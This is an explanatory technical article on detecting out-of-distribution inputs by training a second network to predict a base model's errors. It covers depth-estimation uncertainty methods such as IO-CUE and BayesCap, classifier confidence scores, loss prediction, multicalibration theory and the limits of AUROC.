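# Out-of-distribution detection by predicting model error: transfer across networks, architectures and unseen corruptions

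## What does it mean to detect unfamiliar inputs by predicting a model's errors?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from outside the distribution of the model's training data. This is useful because models tend to be less accurate on unfamiliar data, often with no visible sign in the output. One way to detect such inputs is to train a second model to predict how large the first model's error will be on each input, and to treat a high prediction as a warning. Because the score reflects expected error, an unfamiliar input that the first model handles accurately should, in principle, get a low score.

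Bramlage and Curio (2025), in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, tried this on depth estimation. They trained a network to estimate a depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to each point in the room, from a single indoor photograph. The photographs came from NYU Depth v2, a standard collection that includes the correct distances. They then froze the network's parameters and trained a second network on about 3,000 images, a tenth of the original training data. The second network takes a photograph and the frozen network's depth map, and estimates the likely error.

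Later tests used other kinds of images: rooms flipped left to right, blurred rooms, and street scenes from ApolloScape, an outdoor driving dataset. A flipped room is still plausible, and its correct depth map is the original one flipped. Street scenes include distances that no room has. The second network works if its error estimates rise on images whose depth maps are unreliable and stay low on the rest.

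### Terms

The frozen depth network is the *base model*, the trained network whose errors we want to predict. The second network is the *failure predictor*. In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, Han and Zhang (2024) call the base model the "mentee" and the failure predictor the "mentor". The failure predictor trains on the *probe set*, which must be labelled because finding the base model's errors requires comparing its outputs with correct answers.

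A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A *corruption* is a synthetic change to an input, such as blur, noise or a colour change, that leaves the correct answer known. Corruptions are popular in experiments because the experimenter can shift the data and still count the model's mistakes. A network's *architecture* is the types of layers it has and how they connect. It doesn't include the weights, which are numbers set by training, so two networks with the same architecture can have different weights and therefore make different mistakes.

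Errors also have more than one cause. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise in the data: if a sensor returns scattered readings along the edge of a table, no network can predict the next reading exactly. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from what the model has not learned, such as the look of a flipped kitchen. Bramlage and Curio write the total variance of the answer y for an input x, given training data D, as a sum:

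Var(y | x, D) = σ²(x) + Var_θ[μ_θ(x)]

Here σ²(x) is the variance of the noise at x, and μ_θ(x) is the prediction of a network with parameters θ. The last term is how much that prediction varies across all the parameter settings that fit the training data. Nobody can compute this term exactly for a large network, so researchers usually estimate it from the disagreement within an *ensemble* of networks trained separately on the same task. Bramlage and Curio's comparison ensemble requires training five networks, whereas a failure predictor needs only one existing network.

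The division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less clear than the formula suggests. *JUCAL* (2026), which describes a calibration method for classifiers, gives the common reading, in which epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data accumulate and aleatoric uncertainty does not. It adds that measuring an extra feature of each input can reduce the aleatoric part. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a counterexample to the common reading, with one bit of uncertainty that is not noise and that no amount of data from the deployment distribution can remove, though a single observation of another kind can. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that researchers use the two terms in different ways. *Position* (2025), on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites evidence that aleatoric estimators detect OOD inputs about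 as well as epistemic ones. Failure prediction doesn't require a clear division, because a failure predictor trains on errors, and an error of 0.4 metres is the same size whether noise or missing knowledge caused it.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that safety engineers really need to reject wrong outputs, and that OOD detection is a proxy for this. They define the scope of a base model f as the set of inputs x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where Ω(x) is the correct answer. *Failure prediction*, which they call "out-of-model-scope" detection, means deciding whether an input lies outside that scope. OOD detection only determines whether the input lies outside the training distribution. That depends on the task and the training data, so replacing the base model with a much better one leaves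 every OOD label unchanged.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting a model's errors require different decisions when the model answers a shifted input correctly. Guérin and colleagues brightened test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and frog. At a brightness factor of 4, their classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 37.9%, but it still correctly labelled one very bright image of a cat. A perfect OOD detector would reject that image even though the label was correct.

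A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs can reject many that the model handles correctly. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied monitors for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor ignored the network and compared four simple image properties, including brightness and the amount of edges, with their range in the training data. Under the heaviest simulated fog, the network handled about 71% of the images correctly, but the monitor rejected 94% of those correctly handled images.

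The tasks also differ when a model is wrong about a familiar input. In one of Guérin and colleagues' examples, a model classifies an unaltered test photograph of a frog as "ship". In depth estimation, mirrors can cause such errors. They are common in rooms, so there is no reason for an OOD detector to reject a photograph for containing one. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) evaluates current depth networks on 123 NYU photographs with annotated real mirrors. For six networks of the Depth Anything family, the relative error inside the mirror was 1.7 to 3.4 times the error outside it. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports similar trouble with glass, even for the best networks that predict depth in metres. Bramlage and Curio used different networks, so these figures do not apply to theirs, but the mirror photographs come from the same collection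 as their photographs.

Inputs from unknown classes are a special case because the model always gets them wrong. A ten-class CIFAR-10 model cannot correctly label a picture of a dinosaur, for example, because "dinosaur" is not among its outputs. Rejecting such inputs therefore never discards a correct answer, but it still leaves the model's errors on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues measured this problem by simulating a flawless OOD detector, which they could do because they knew where each benchmark image came from. In 18 tests with novel classes, every rejection was justified, but the median share of the base model's errors that the detector caught was below 93%. With corruptions and adversarial attacks (small changes designed to cause a mistake), the detector missed more errors and also discarded correct answers.

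That 93% depends heavily on the share of inputs that are novel. If half are novel and the base model errs on 8% of the familiar ones, a flawless novelty detector catches 100 errors for every 8 it misses, or about 93% of all errors. If only one input in a hundred is novel, which is probably closer to most deployments, the same detector catches about 11%.

Failure prediction has the clearer definition, too. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of the test images, accuracy fell to 80.4%. Whether those images count as OOD is a matter of taste, while whether the classifier got each one right is not. (For depth the matter is less crisp, since every estimate is off by some amount and someone has to choose a tolerance or forecast the amount itself.)

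OOD detection can still catch failures that a monitor aimed at failures misses. Dario and colleagues also tested such a monitor, which recorded the range of the runway network's internal values on correct detections and rejected anything outside that range. On the ordinary test images, it caught about as many errors as the image-property check, with less than half as many false alarms. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, however, the network failed on 82% of the images, and the monitor missed nearly all of those failures, while the image-property check caught every one. Dario and colleagues recommend running both kinds of monitor in sequence. The result shows that a monitor tied to the base model's internals can break under the same shift that breaks the base model. It doesn't show how a predictor trained on actual errors would perform, because this monitor was built only from correct detections.

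Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, also use separate scores for novelty and correctness, and accept an answer only when both meet their thresholds. The novelty score helped with inputs very unlike the training data but added little for inputs similar to it.

### Confidence, features and the wrong question

Using one score to detect both errors and OOD inputs goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which states the two problems separately but proposes the same simple baseline for each. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for every class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The largest of these is the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP). A low MSP counts as a sign of an error or an OOD input.

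Hendrycks and Gimpel scored MSP by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-10, MSP reached 0.93 at separating wrong answers from right ones and 0.95 at separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes. MSP doesn't always do well at both tasks. For a network that tags parts of speech in Wall Street Journal text, it scored 0.96 at finding errors but only 0.61 at distinguishing weblog text from newspaper text.

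MSP was unreliable as a literal probability from the start. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits tended to score even higher.

Many later detectors use either the logits, as MSP does, or the features, which are the values in the layer just before the logits. A feature-based detector typically measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither approach measures the probability that an input came from a different distribution. Distance in feature space shows whether the model's internal representation is atypical, and a logit score shows whether the model is uncertain between the labels it has. A classifier trained only to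 tell cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an airplane, so it may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog.

They support this with a small experiment. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy on those classes. When they gave it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and a standard feature-distance score distinguished dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. A classifier can also be rightly uncertain about images from its own training distribution. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, show several objects that each deserve a label. They argue that ensembles don't solve the problem, because epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, but unfamiliar inputs still exist.

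Much of this argument is weaker when the goal is to predict error. Low confidence on a photograph of several objects is a false alarm for an OOD detector, but a classifier probably does make more mistakes on such photographs, so a failure predictor should score them high. If blur doesn't change a network's features, its answer will usually stay the same too, and there is no new error to flag. Dario and colleagues reclassify any detector that uses a model's features or outputs as a failure monitor, and say researchers should judge it by how well it predicts whether the model was right.

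The dog with a cat's features is harder to dismiss. The network misclassifies it confidently, and its features are indistinguishable from a real cat's, so a failure predictor that uses only features or logits can't detect the mistake any better than an OOD detector can. Bramlage and Curio's predictor also takes the image as input, which contains the information needed to tell the two apart, but whether it has learned to use that information depends on the probe set.

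Existing OOD detectors are also not good at predicting a model's failures. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports that no widely used method beat a softmax baseline across a range of realistic failure sources. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) makes the same point about techniques tuned to OOD detection. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) still treat maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the standard baseline. Their explanation is that feature distances mostly measure how well the classes separate, which MSP already reflects.

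MSP also fails to detect some changes in the features, because it reduces them all to one number. In one vision network with 768 feature dimensions, a small change in any of 767 directions leaves MSP almost unchanged. Shin and Kim therefore added a distance score computed on the directions that carry little class information. The combination matched or beat MSP alone in 382 of 385 comparisons under distribution shift, with the smallest gains where MSP already ranked errors well.

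All of these results concern classifiers. Bramlage and Curio's depth network outputs distances rather than class probabilities, so it has no MSP, and any warning about an unfamiliar input must be based on another signal.

### What can change after training

A failure predictor learns from one base model's errors on one probe set, but it can then be applied to a different base model or different data. The simplest change is new data. The base model and failure predictor stay the same, but the images are blurred, flipped or drawn from a different source, so the predictor must predict errors on images unlike any in its probe set.

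A newly trained network with the same architecture may also replace the base model. Guérin and colleagues point out that new weights will probably change the model's scope, and therefore the ideal monitor. Bramlage and Curio trained four more depth networks on the NYU images, each with a different alteration added during training (flips, colour changes, blur or greyscale), and paired all four with a failure predictor trained only on unaltered images. A network trained on flipped images should do better on them, so the correct predicted error for the same photograph should be lower. A predictor given only the photograph could not detect this change, which is one reason to give it the base model's output as well.

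A new architecture is a larger change of the same kind. Han and Zhang use two base models: a ResNet50, which builds its features from local image filters, and a vision transformer, which relates distant patches of an image to one another. They test whether a predictor trained on one model's mistakes can predict the other's. At prediction time the predictor takes only the image as input, so it can succeed only to the extent that both models fail on the same images.

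## How is a failure predictor trained, and what can it learn?

Training a failure predictor is ordinary supervised learning. The developer runs the base model on the probe set and records a number describing the model's error on each input. The failure predictor then learns to predict that number without access to the correct answer. Researchers have used four main kinds of number, and the choice determines whether we can read a forecast as a probability or an amount of error, or can only use it to rank inputs.

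One example illustrates most of the targets for classifiers. Suppose a network assigns a photograph of a dog probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for fox.

### A right-or-wrong label

The simplest target is a label c, which is 1 if the base model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For the dog photograph c = 0, because the network's top class is cat. The predictor outputs a number q between 0 and 1, and training minimises the binary cross-entropy loss:

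−c log q − (1 − c) log(1 − q)

If the base model is right on 80% of a group of inputs that the predictor can't distinguish, the average loss over that group is lowest at q = 0.8. The forecast q is therefore an estimate of the probability that the base model is right, at least for data like the probe set.

*Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2020) introduces RED, which uses the same label c but predicts only the gap c − MSP, then adds it to MSP to get the final score. For the dog photograph, the gap is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The predictor is a Gaussian process, a model that bases each prediction on the most similar training examples and gives it a variance. RED measures similarity using both the input and the classifier's full set of probabilities. If neither resembles anything in the training data, the predicted gap shrinks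 towards zero and its variance grows, so the score falls back to MSP and the larger variance indicates that there is little evidence for it.

A failure predictor trained on right-or-wrong labels has few mistakes to learn from when the classifier is accurate, and the labels don't distinguish a near miss from a confident mistake.

### The probability of the true class

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, replaced the label with the probability that the base model gave to the correct class:

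TCP(x, y) = P(Y = y | x)

For the dog photograph this is 0.3. If the true class has a probability above 1/2, no other class can have a higher one, so the answer is right. With K classes, the top class always has a probability of at least 1/K, so a true-class probability below 1/K means the answer is wrong. Between 1/K and 1/2, the answer can be right or wrong. Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between right and wrong answers in practice on CIFAR-10, possibly because modern networks tend to output extreme probabilities.

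The true class is unknown when the model is in use, so a second network has to estimate this probability. This network, ConfidNet, passes the base classifier's last features through five further layers and outputs an estimate ĉ(x). Training minimizes the squared difference (ĉ(x) − TCP(x, y))². A later training stage also adjusts a copy of the base model's feature layers, leaving the original unchanged.

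ConfidNet detected errors slightly better when trained to predict the true-class probability than when trained on the right-or-wrong label. The area under the precision-recall curve, with errors as the positive class, was 49.9% versus 48.0% on CIFAR-10 and 50.5% versus 49.0% on CamVid, a set of road scenes in which the network labels every pixel. ConfidNet also beat MSP in all six settings tested, but always by less than 0.01 in AUROC.

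A predictor trained with squared error on the true-class probability, however, learns the average of that probability rather than the chance that the network is right. Suppose a two-class network outputs 0.6 and 0.4 for a group of inputs, and those probabilities are accurate. The network is right 60% of the time, but the true-class probability is 0.6 in 60% of cases and 0.4 in the rest, which averages 0.52.

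### The size of the loss

A classifier's cross-entropy loss is −log TCP, or about 1.2 for the dog photograph, so ConfidNet already predicts a loss in another form. Predicting the loss directly is more general, because every trained network has one, whatever its task. Segment Anything, a widely used model that outlines objects in images, includes a module that estimates how well each outline overlaps the true one. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) gives this as an example of loss prediction in industry.

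Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, wanted to find the unlabelled images most worth paying someone to label. They attached a small module to several layers of a network and trained both together. Their first attempt minimised the squared difference between the predicted loss l̂ and the actual loss l. It failed, because the network's losses shrank as it learned and the module mostly tracked that general decline. They then compared the examples in pairs:

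max(0, −s · (l̂ᵢ − l̂ⱼ) + ξ), where s = +1 if lᵢ > lⱼ and −1 otherwise

The experiments used a margin ξ of 1. Suppose the actual losses are 1.2 and 0.3. Predictions of 5 and 3 are in the right order and more than 1 apart, so the penalty is zero. Predictions of 3.4 and 3 are also in the right order but only 0.4 apart, so the penalty is 0.6. The penalties would be the same if the actual losses were 120 and 0.3, so the module learns the order of the losses but not their sizes.

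The predictor also doesn't always rank inputs by average loss. Suppose input A always has a loss of 1, while input B has a loss of 0 in 60% of cases and 10 in 40%. B's average loss is 4, but A has the higher loss in most comparisons. For these two inputs alone, the pairwise loss is lowest when A scores above B by exactly the margin. A user who cares about rare, large errors would want the opposite ranking.

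Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, applied loss prediction to large vision transformers. Training the predictor and the classifier together made both worse, so they froze the classifier and trained the predictor on its stored features. This cut the training time for one large model from 18 days to under two and a half hours. Freezing also stops the classifier's losses from shrinking, so the squared difference would have worked, but they chose the pairwise loss because later users might want to adapt the predictor to a task with a different loss scale. *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation* (2025) adopts both the freezing and the pairwise loss.

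Kirchhof and colleagues wanted scores that transfer to new datasets. They counted an image as a failure if its nearest neighbour in feature space belonged to another class. The predictor's AUROC was 0.791 on its training data and up to 0.758 on new datasets, and it generalised well to eleven of the twelve. The researchers conclude that it had mostly learned aleatoric uncertainty. It gave higher scores to images that human annotators found ambiguous (AUROC 0.701), and its scores were consistent between familiar and unfamiliar datasets. This consistency is a poor sign for OOD detection, although the scores did rise when the researchers degraded the images.

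### The variance of the error

A depth network's error is a distance, so a natural forecast is its spread. Upadhyay, Karthik and colleagues (2022), in *BayesCap*, train a second network that receives only the base model's output ŷ, such as a depth map. It has to reproduce that output as ỹ and also predict two numbers for each pixel, a scale α and a shape β. The loss is:

λ(ỹ − ŷ)² + (|ỹ − y|/α)^β − log(β/α) + log Γ(1/β)

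The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the copy close to the original. The rest is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer y under a generalised Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution that has heavier tails as β falls and is the ordinary Gaussian at β = 2. The predicted variance is α²Γ(3/β)/Γ(1/β), where Γ is the gamma function.

Bramlage and Curio simplify this. Their method, IO-CUE (input-output-conditioned uncertainty estimation), doesn't copy the base model's output. It takes the frozen prediction f(x) as the centre of a Gaussian and learns only the variance g, using both the photograph and the depth map:

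(f(x) − y)²/(2g) + ½ log g

The first term is large when the forecast is small compared with the actual squared error. The second term increases with g, so the predictor cannot keep its loss low by always forecasting a huge variance.

We can work out what this loss teaches. Let S be the average squared error over all cases that look the same to g. The predictor has to give them all one forecast, so its average loss on them is:

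L(g) = S/(2g) + ½ log g

The derivative is:

L′(g) = −S/(2g²) + 1/(2g) = (g − S)/(2g²)

This is negative when g is below S and positive when g is above it, so the best forecast is g = S, the expected squared error given the predictor's input. Suppose a pixel's error is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6 metres. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, and the best forecast is their mean, 0.20. The average loss is −0.30 at that forecast, −0.23 at a forecast of 0.36 and 0.89 at a forecast of 0.04, so forecasting too little error raises the loss much more than forecasting too much. The square root of 0.20 is 0.45 metres, slightly more than the average error of 0.4, because squaring gives large errors extra weight.

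If the predictor sees the full input x, we can split S into two parts. Write the correct answer as y = μ(x) + noise, where the noise averages zero and has variance σ²(x). Then:

E[(f(x) − y)² | x] = σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

The last term is the squared bias, where the bias is the error that this particular network makes every time. The predictor learns only the sum of the terms. If the two errors in the example are +0.2 and +0.6, the bias is 0.4 and the noise is ±0.2, which gives 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. If they are −0.2 and +0.6, the bias is 0.2 and the noise is ±0.4, which also gives 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

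Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble does not measure squared bias. If five depth networks all misjudge mirrors in the same way, their predictions agree and the ensemble does not reveal the error. A failure predictor can learn that bias from labelled examples, but only if the probe set contains mirrors.

Bramlage and Curio describe their objective as convex in g, which would mean that the loss curve bends upwards everywhere. It doesn't. The second derivative is:

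L″(g) = (2S − g)/(2g³)

This is negative once g exceeds 2S, or 0.40 in the example. The loss is convex in h = log g, because it becomes (S/2)e^(−h) + h/2, whose second derivative, (S/2)e^(−h), is positive whenever S is positive. The minimum is at g = S either way, so the slip doesn't affect the result, but it does matter for training. When g is far too large, the slope is close to zero with respect to g but close to ½ with respect to h, so a network that outputs h should recover from a bad start more easily. In either case, the loss is not convex in the network's weights.

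On ordinary NYU test photographs, Bramlage and Curio measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual error, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. IO-CUE reached 0.53, BayesCap 0.35 and a five-network ensemble 0.40. Even a perfect variance forecast would score below 1, because each actual error is partly random. BayesCap is the more direct comparison because it also forecasts the errors of a frozen network, while the ensemble produces its own depth maps and so makes different errors. IO-CUE also predicted the size of the errors well on these photographs. Its calibration error, which measures how far the forecast ranges miss their intended coverage, rounded to 0.00, compared with 0.12 for BayesCap.

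The advantage was less consistent on nine small tabular datasets. IO-CUE gave the correct answers a higher likelihood than BayesCap did on six of them, the same likelihood on one and a lower likelihood on two. BayesCap's only input on these datasets is a single predicted number, so that number alone must contain a good deal of information about the likely error.

### What the predictor sees

A predictor's best forecast is an average over all cases that give it the same input, so its input limits what it can learn. BayesCap receives only the base model's output, so it must give two photographs the same forecast if the base model produces the same depth map for both, even if one photograph is much noisier. Bramlage and Curio show this limit with artificial data whose noise varies with the input. A predictor that received the input recovered the noise pattern, but one that received only the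 base model's output did not.

Combining the input and the output goes back at least to *Quantifying Point-Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks via Residual Estimation* (Qiu, Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2019). Its method, RIO, is the regression version of RED. RIO fits a Gaussian process to the signed error y − f(x), with a similarity measure that sums an input term and an output term. Across twelve tabular datasets, both terms together generally worked better than either alone.

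| Source | What the predictor learns | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and Miikkulainen (RED) | Gap between the right-or-wrong label and MSP | Input and class probabilities |
| Corbière and colleagues (ConfidNet) | Probability of the true class | Inner features |
| Yoo and Kweon | Order of the losses | Inner features from several layers |
| Kirchhof and colleagues | Order of the losses | Inner features |
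| Upadhyay and colleagues (BayesCap) | Scale and shape of the error distribution | Output |
| Bramlage and Curio (IO-CUE) | Variance of the error | Input and output |
| Qiu and colleagues (RIO) | Signed error and its variance | Input and output |

In principle the output should be redundant. For one fixed network, f(x) is a function of x, so anyone who knows the photograph and the network's weights can compute the depth map. Therefore:

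E[(f(x) − y)² | x, f(x)] = E[(f(x) − y)² | x]

With unlimited data and a flexible enough predictor, adding the base model's output or inner features changes nothing. With a few thousand examples, the output can still help, because the predictor would otherwise have to work out the base model's answer from pixels. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* makes the same distinction between features that the base model computes, which save the predictor work, and features from another model or a human expert, which may contain information that the input lacks.

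The base model's output is no longer redundant once someone replaces that model, because the right forecast for the same photograph may change. The depth map could reveal that change, but IO-CUE trains on the outputs of a single network, so the predictor never sees the same photograph with a different depth map during training. Only tests on other networks can show whether it responds correctly.

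Bramlage and Curio prove that there is a function that is zero for the kinds of output the base model gives on familiar inputs and grows with distance from those outputs. Adding this function to the noise level would give a good OOD score, but the proof doesn't show that training finds it. On a probe set of clean images, the distance is always zero, so a predictor that ignores distance fits exactly as well as one that reacts strongly to it. Their corollary therefore requires a probe set with diverse examples from both inside and outside the training distribution.

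### Training data and simple predictors

By the derivation above, IO-CUE's predictor learns the expected squared error on its probe set, which is a tenth of the base model's own training data. Networks usually make smaller errors on data they trained on than on new data, so the predictor may underestimate the error on new data. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, describe the extreme case, where a large network can fit every training example exactly, noise included. The errors are then zero, and so is the best variance forecast on that data. They therefore fit the variance on data held out from the base model's training.

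IO-CUE's good calibration on the NYU test set suggests that its base network was far from that extreme. Corbière and colleagues found that training ConfidNet on held-out data made it worse in five of six settings. For a small network on the MNIST handwritten digits, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 57.3% to 33.4%. They attribute the worse results to a small held-out set having too few mistakes. At equal accuracy, a tenth of the data contains about a ninth as many errors as the rest. The exception was CIFAR-100, where the classifier was right on 96% of its training images but only 66% of the held-out ones. The held-out set therefore had nearly as many errors as the larger training set, and using it helped slightly. Held-out data are thus the safer choice when a network fits its training data closely, provided there are enough held-out data.

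For regression, every held-out example provides an error of some size, so "enough" can be surprisingly few. Jordahn and colleagues keep the base network frozen and take its inner values zˡ(x) at each layer l. They fit one linear variance predictor, or head, per layer:

σ²ₗ(x) = softplus(wₗ · zˡ(x))

Softplus is a smooth function that keeps the result positive. The heads train on the same Gaussian loss as IO-CUE, and the final forecast is an equally weighted mixture of the Gaussians from all the layers. On one molecular property, 200 held-out examples, about 0.2% the size of the training set, were enough to beat networks trained from the start to predict both the mean and the variance. With the full held-out sets, this method gave the best likelihood on 10 of 13 prediction tasks, even though the competing networks also used the held-out data to rescale their variances.

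The middle layers mostly gave better forecasts than the last one. Jordahn and colleagues illustrate a likely reason with data in which one input variable determines the average answer and a second determines only the noise. A network trained to predict the average does not need the second variable, so its later layers may drop it. The last layer would then lack the information needed to predict the variance. This is a problem for any failure predictor that uses only the last layer's features.

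Making the predictor more complex did not help much. A small neural network did worse than a linear head on one molecular property, even after tuning. Across all 13 tasks, a small network on the last layer could match the best linear head on a middle layer, but only with well-chosen regularisation. By contrast, Bramlage and Curio's results improved with the size of the predictor, and they conclude that it needs to be about as complex as the base model. The results probably differ because IO-CUE starts from pixels and has to learn its own features, while a linear head uses features that the base network has already learned.

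A linear head has a drawback for OOD detection. Its forecast changes along only one direction in the feature space, rising one way and falling the other. Jordahn and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot represent a variance that grows in every direction away from a region. An unfamiliar input whose features are shifted in the falling direction gets a lower forecast than a familiar one.

### What the base model doesn't already provide

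A classifier's probabilities already imply an estimate of its own error, so why should a second model trained on the same kind of data estimate that error any better? *When does a predictor know its own loss?* answers this for models that output a probability p(x) for a yes-or-no outcome y.

A model that predicts whether borrowers will default can be scored by the squared loss (y − p)², where p is the predicted probability of default and y is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise. If the model gives a borrower a 20% chance of default and that is accurate, the average loss is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. In general, the average loss when p is accurate is H(p) = p(1 − p). H(p) can be computed from p alone, so a failure predictor is useful only if it forecasts the loss better than H(p) does. Its *advantage* is the mean squared error of H(p) as a forecast of the loss, minus the mean squared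 error of its own forecasts.

A model is *calibrated* if, among all the cases where it outputs 20%, the outcome happens 20% of the time. *Multicalibration* requires this to hold within many subgroups as well, such as teachers or people under 30. Formally, we choose a class C of weight functions c, which can depend on the prediction, the input and any available features φ(x), and take values between −1 and 1. The multicalibration error is:

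MCE(C, p) = max over c in C of |E[(y − p(x)) · c(φ(x))]|

It is large if some weight function picks out cases where the model's probabilities are systematically too high or too low.

Now let F be a set of possible loss predictors f. The theorem says that, up to a square root, the best advantage in this set and the multicalibration error are large or small together:

½ · (best advantage in F) ≤ MCE(C, p) ≤ √(best advantage in F′)

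The weight functions in C are (f − H(p)) · H′(p), one for each f in F, where H′ is the derivative of H. F′ consists of F plus blends of each f with H(p). If the multicalibration error is 0.01, no predictor in F has an advantage above 0.02. If the error is 0.1, some predictor in F′ has an advantage of at least 0.01.

The proof depends on one identity:

(actual loss) − H(p) = (y − p) · H′(p)

The left side is the error in the estimate H(p), which a failure predictor has to forecast. The right side is the base model's own prediction error times a factor computable from p. To beat H(p), a predictor's correction f − H(p) must correlate with the left side. It then also correlates with the right side, so (f − H(p)) · H′(p) is a weight function that exposes a calibration failure. Conversely, if a weight function of this form exposes an error of size β, then adding β times the corresponding correction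 to H(p) lowers the mean squared error by at least β².

Suppose the loan model predicts a 20% chance of default for every borrower. Half the borrowers are teachers, who default 10% of the time, and the others default 30% of the time. The model is calibrated overall. Its implied loss is 0.16 for everyone, but the actual average loss is 0.10 for teachers and 0.22 for the others. A failure predictor that sees occupations can learn this difference and gain an advantage of 0.06² = 0.0036. But this advantage comes from a flaw in the loan model, which the developer can fix by changing the probabilities to 10% for teachers and 30% for the others. The implied losses are then accurate for both groups, and the advantage disappears.

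The link fails where H′(p) is zero. For example, if the model outputs 50%, the squared loss is 0.25 whichever way the outcome goes. A failure predictor trained on that loss therefore can't reveal the model's error, even if the true probability is 90%.

The experiments in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* fit the theorem. On two tabular datasets about credit default and bank marketing, failure predictors had clear advantages over poorly calibrated models, such as naive Bayes classifiers and support vector machines. The advantage was negligible for logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks, which were well calibrated, even within subgroups. Such an advantage doesn't guarantee a better ranking. If a model is overconfident everywhere in the same way, a failure predictor can correct the loss estimates without changing the order of the inputs. *What Does It Take to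 Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) uses the result for right-or-wrong loss, and links how well a model predicts its own mistakes to how well it can choose which questions to leave unanswered.

The theorem is less discouraging for depth estimation. When there are only two possible outcomes, knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one. But knowing that a depth estimate near a mirror is probably wrong by half a metre doesn't reveal whether the surface is nearer or farther, so a warning can be useful even when the error can't be corrected. A plain depth network also outputs no probabilities, so the predictor has no built-in error estimate to improve on, and any pattern it learns in the noise is new information. If the sign of the error is predictable, the depth estimate can be corrected too. Qiu and colleagues added RIO's predicted errors to the output of a network that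 estimates people's ages from photographs, and its average error fell from 7.4 to 6.4 years.

The theorem also applies to only one distribution at a time. A classifier can be multicalibrated on clean photographs and badly miscalibrated on blurred ones. The theorem then implies that some failure predictor could beat the classifier's own estimates on the blurred photographs, but a predictor trained only on clean photographs has no examples of those errors to learn from.

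## How do AUROC and related scores judge a failure predictor?

A failure predictor gives each input a score, and researchers usually test those scores with AUROC. We can calculate it by counting pairs. Suppose a base model gets three inputs right and two wrong, with these failure scores:

- right answers: 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4
- wrong answers: 0.35 and 0.8

Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. A pair is in order if the wrong answer has the higher score, and a tie counts as half. The wrong answer at 0.8 scores higher than all three right ones. The one at 0.35 scores higher than the right answers at 0.1 and 0.3, but lower than the one at 0.4. Five of the six pairs are in order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

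Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same. If the scores were predicted depth errors, a predictor whose forecasts were all ten times larger, such as 8 metres instead of 0.8, would get the same AUROC. AUROC therefore tests only a *relative error forecast*, which we use to order inputs from less to more error. An *absolute error forecast*, which we read as an amount of error, needs a different test.

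Rounding can change AUROC by creating ties. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* reports that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, which erases the order among them. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MSP's AUROC at finding errors was 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit ones. A new failure predictor could therefore seem to beat MSP only because rounding lowered MSP's score.

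AUROC also doesn't depend on how common failures are. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of failures and flags 5% of correct answers. Among 10,000 inputs, it gives 4,500 true alarms and 250 false ones if half the inputs are failures, but 90 true alarms and 495 false ones if only 1% are. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for this reason when the goal is to limit the share of alarms that are false.

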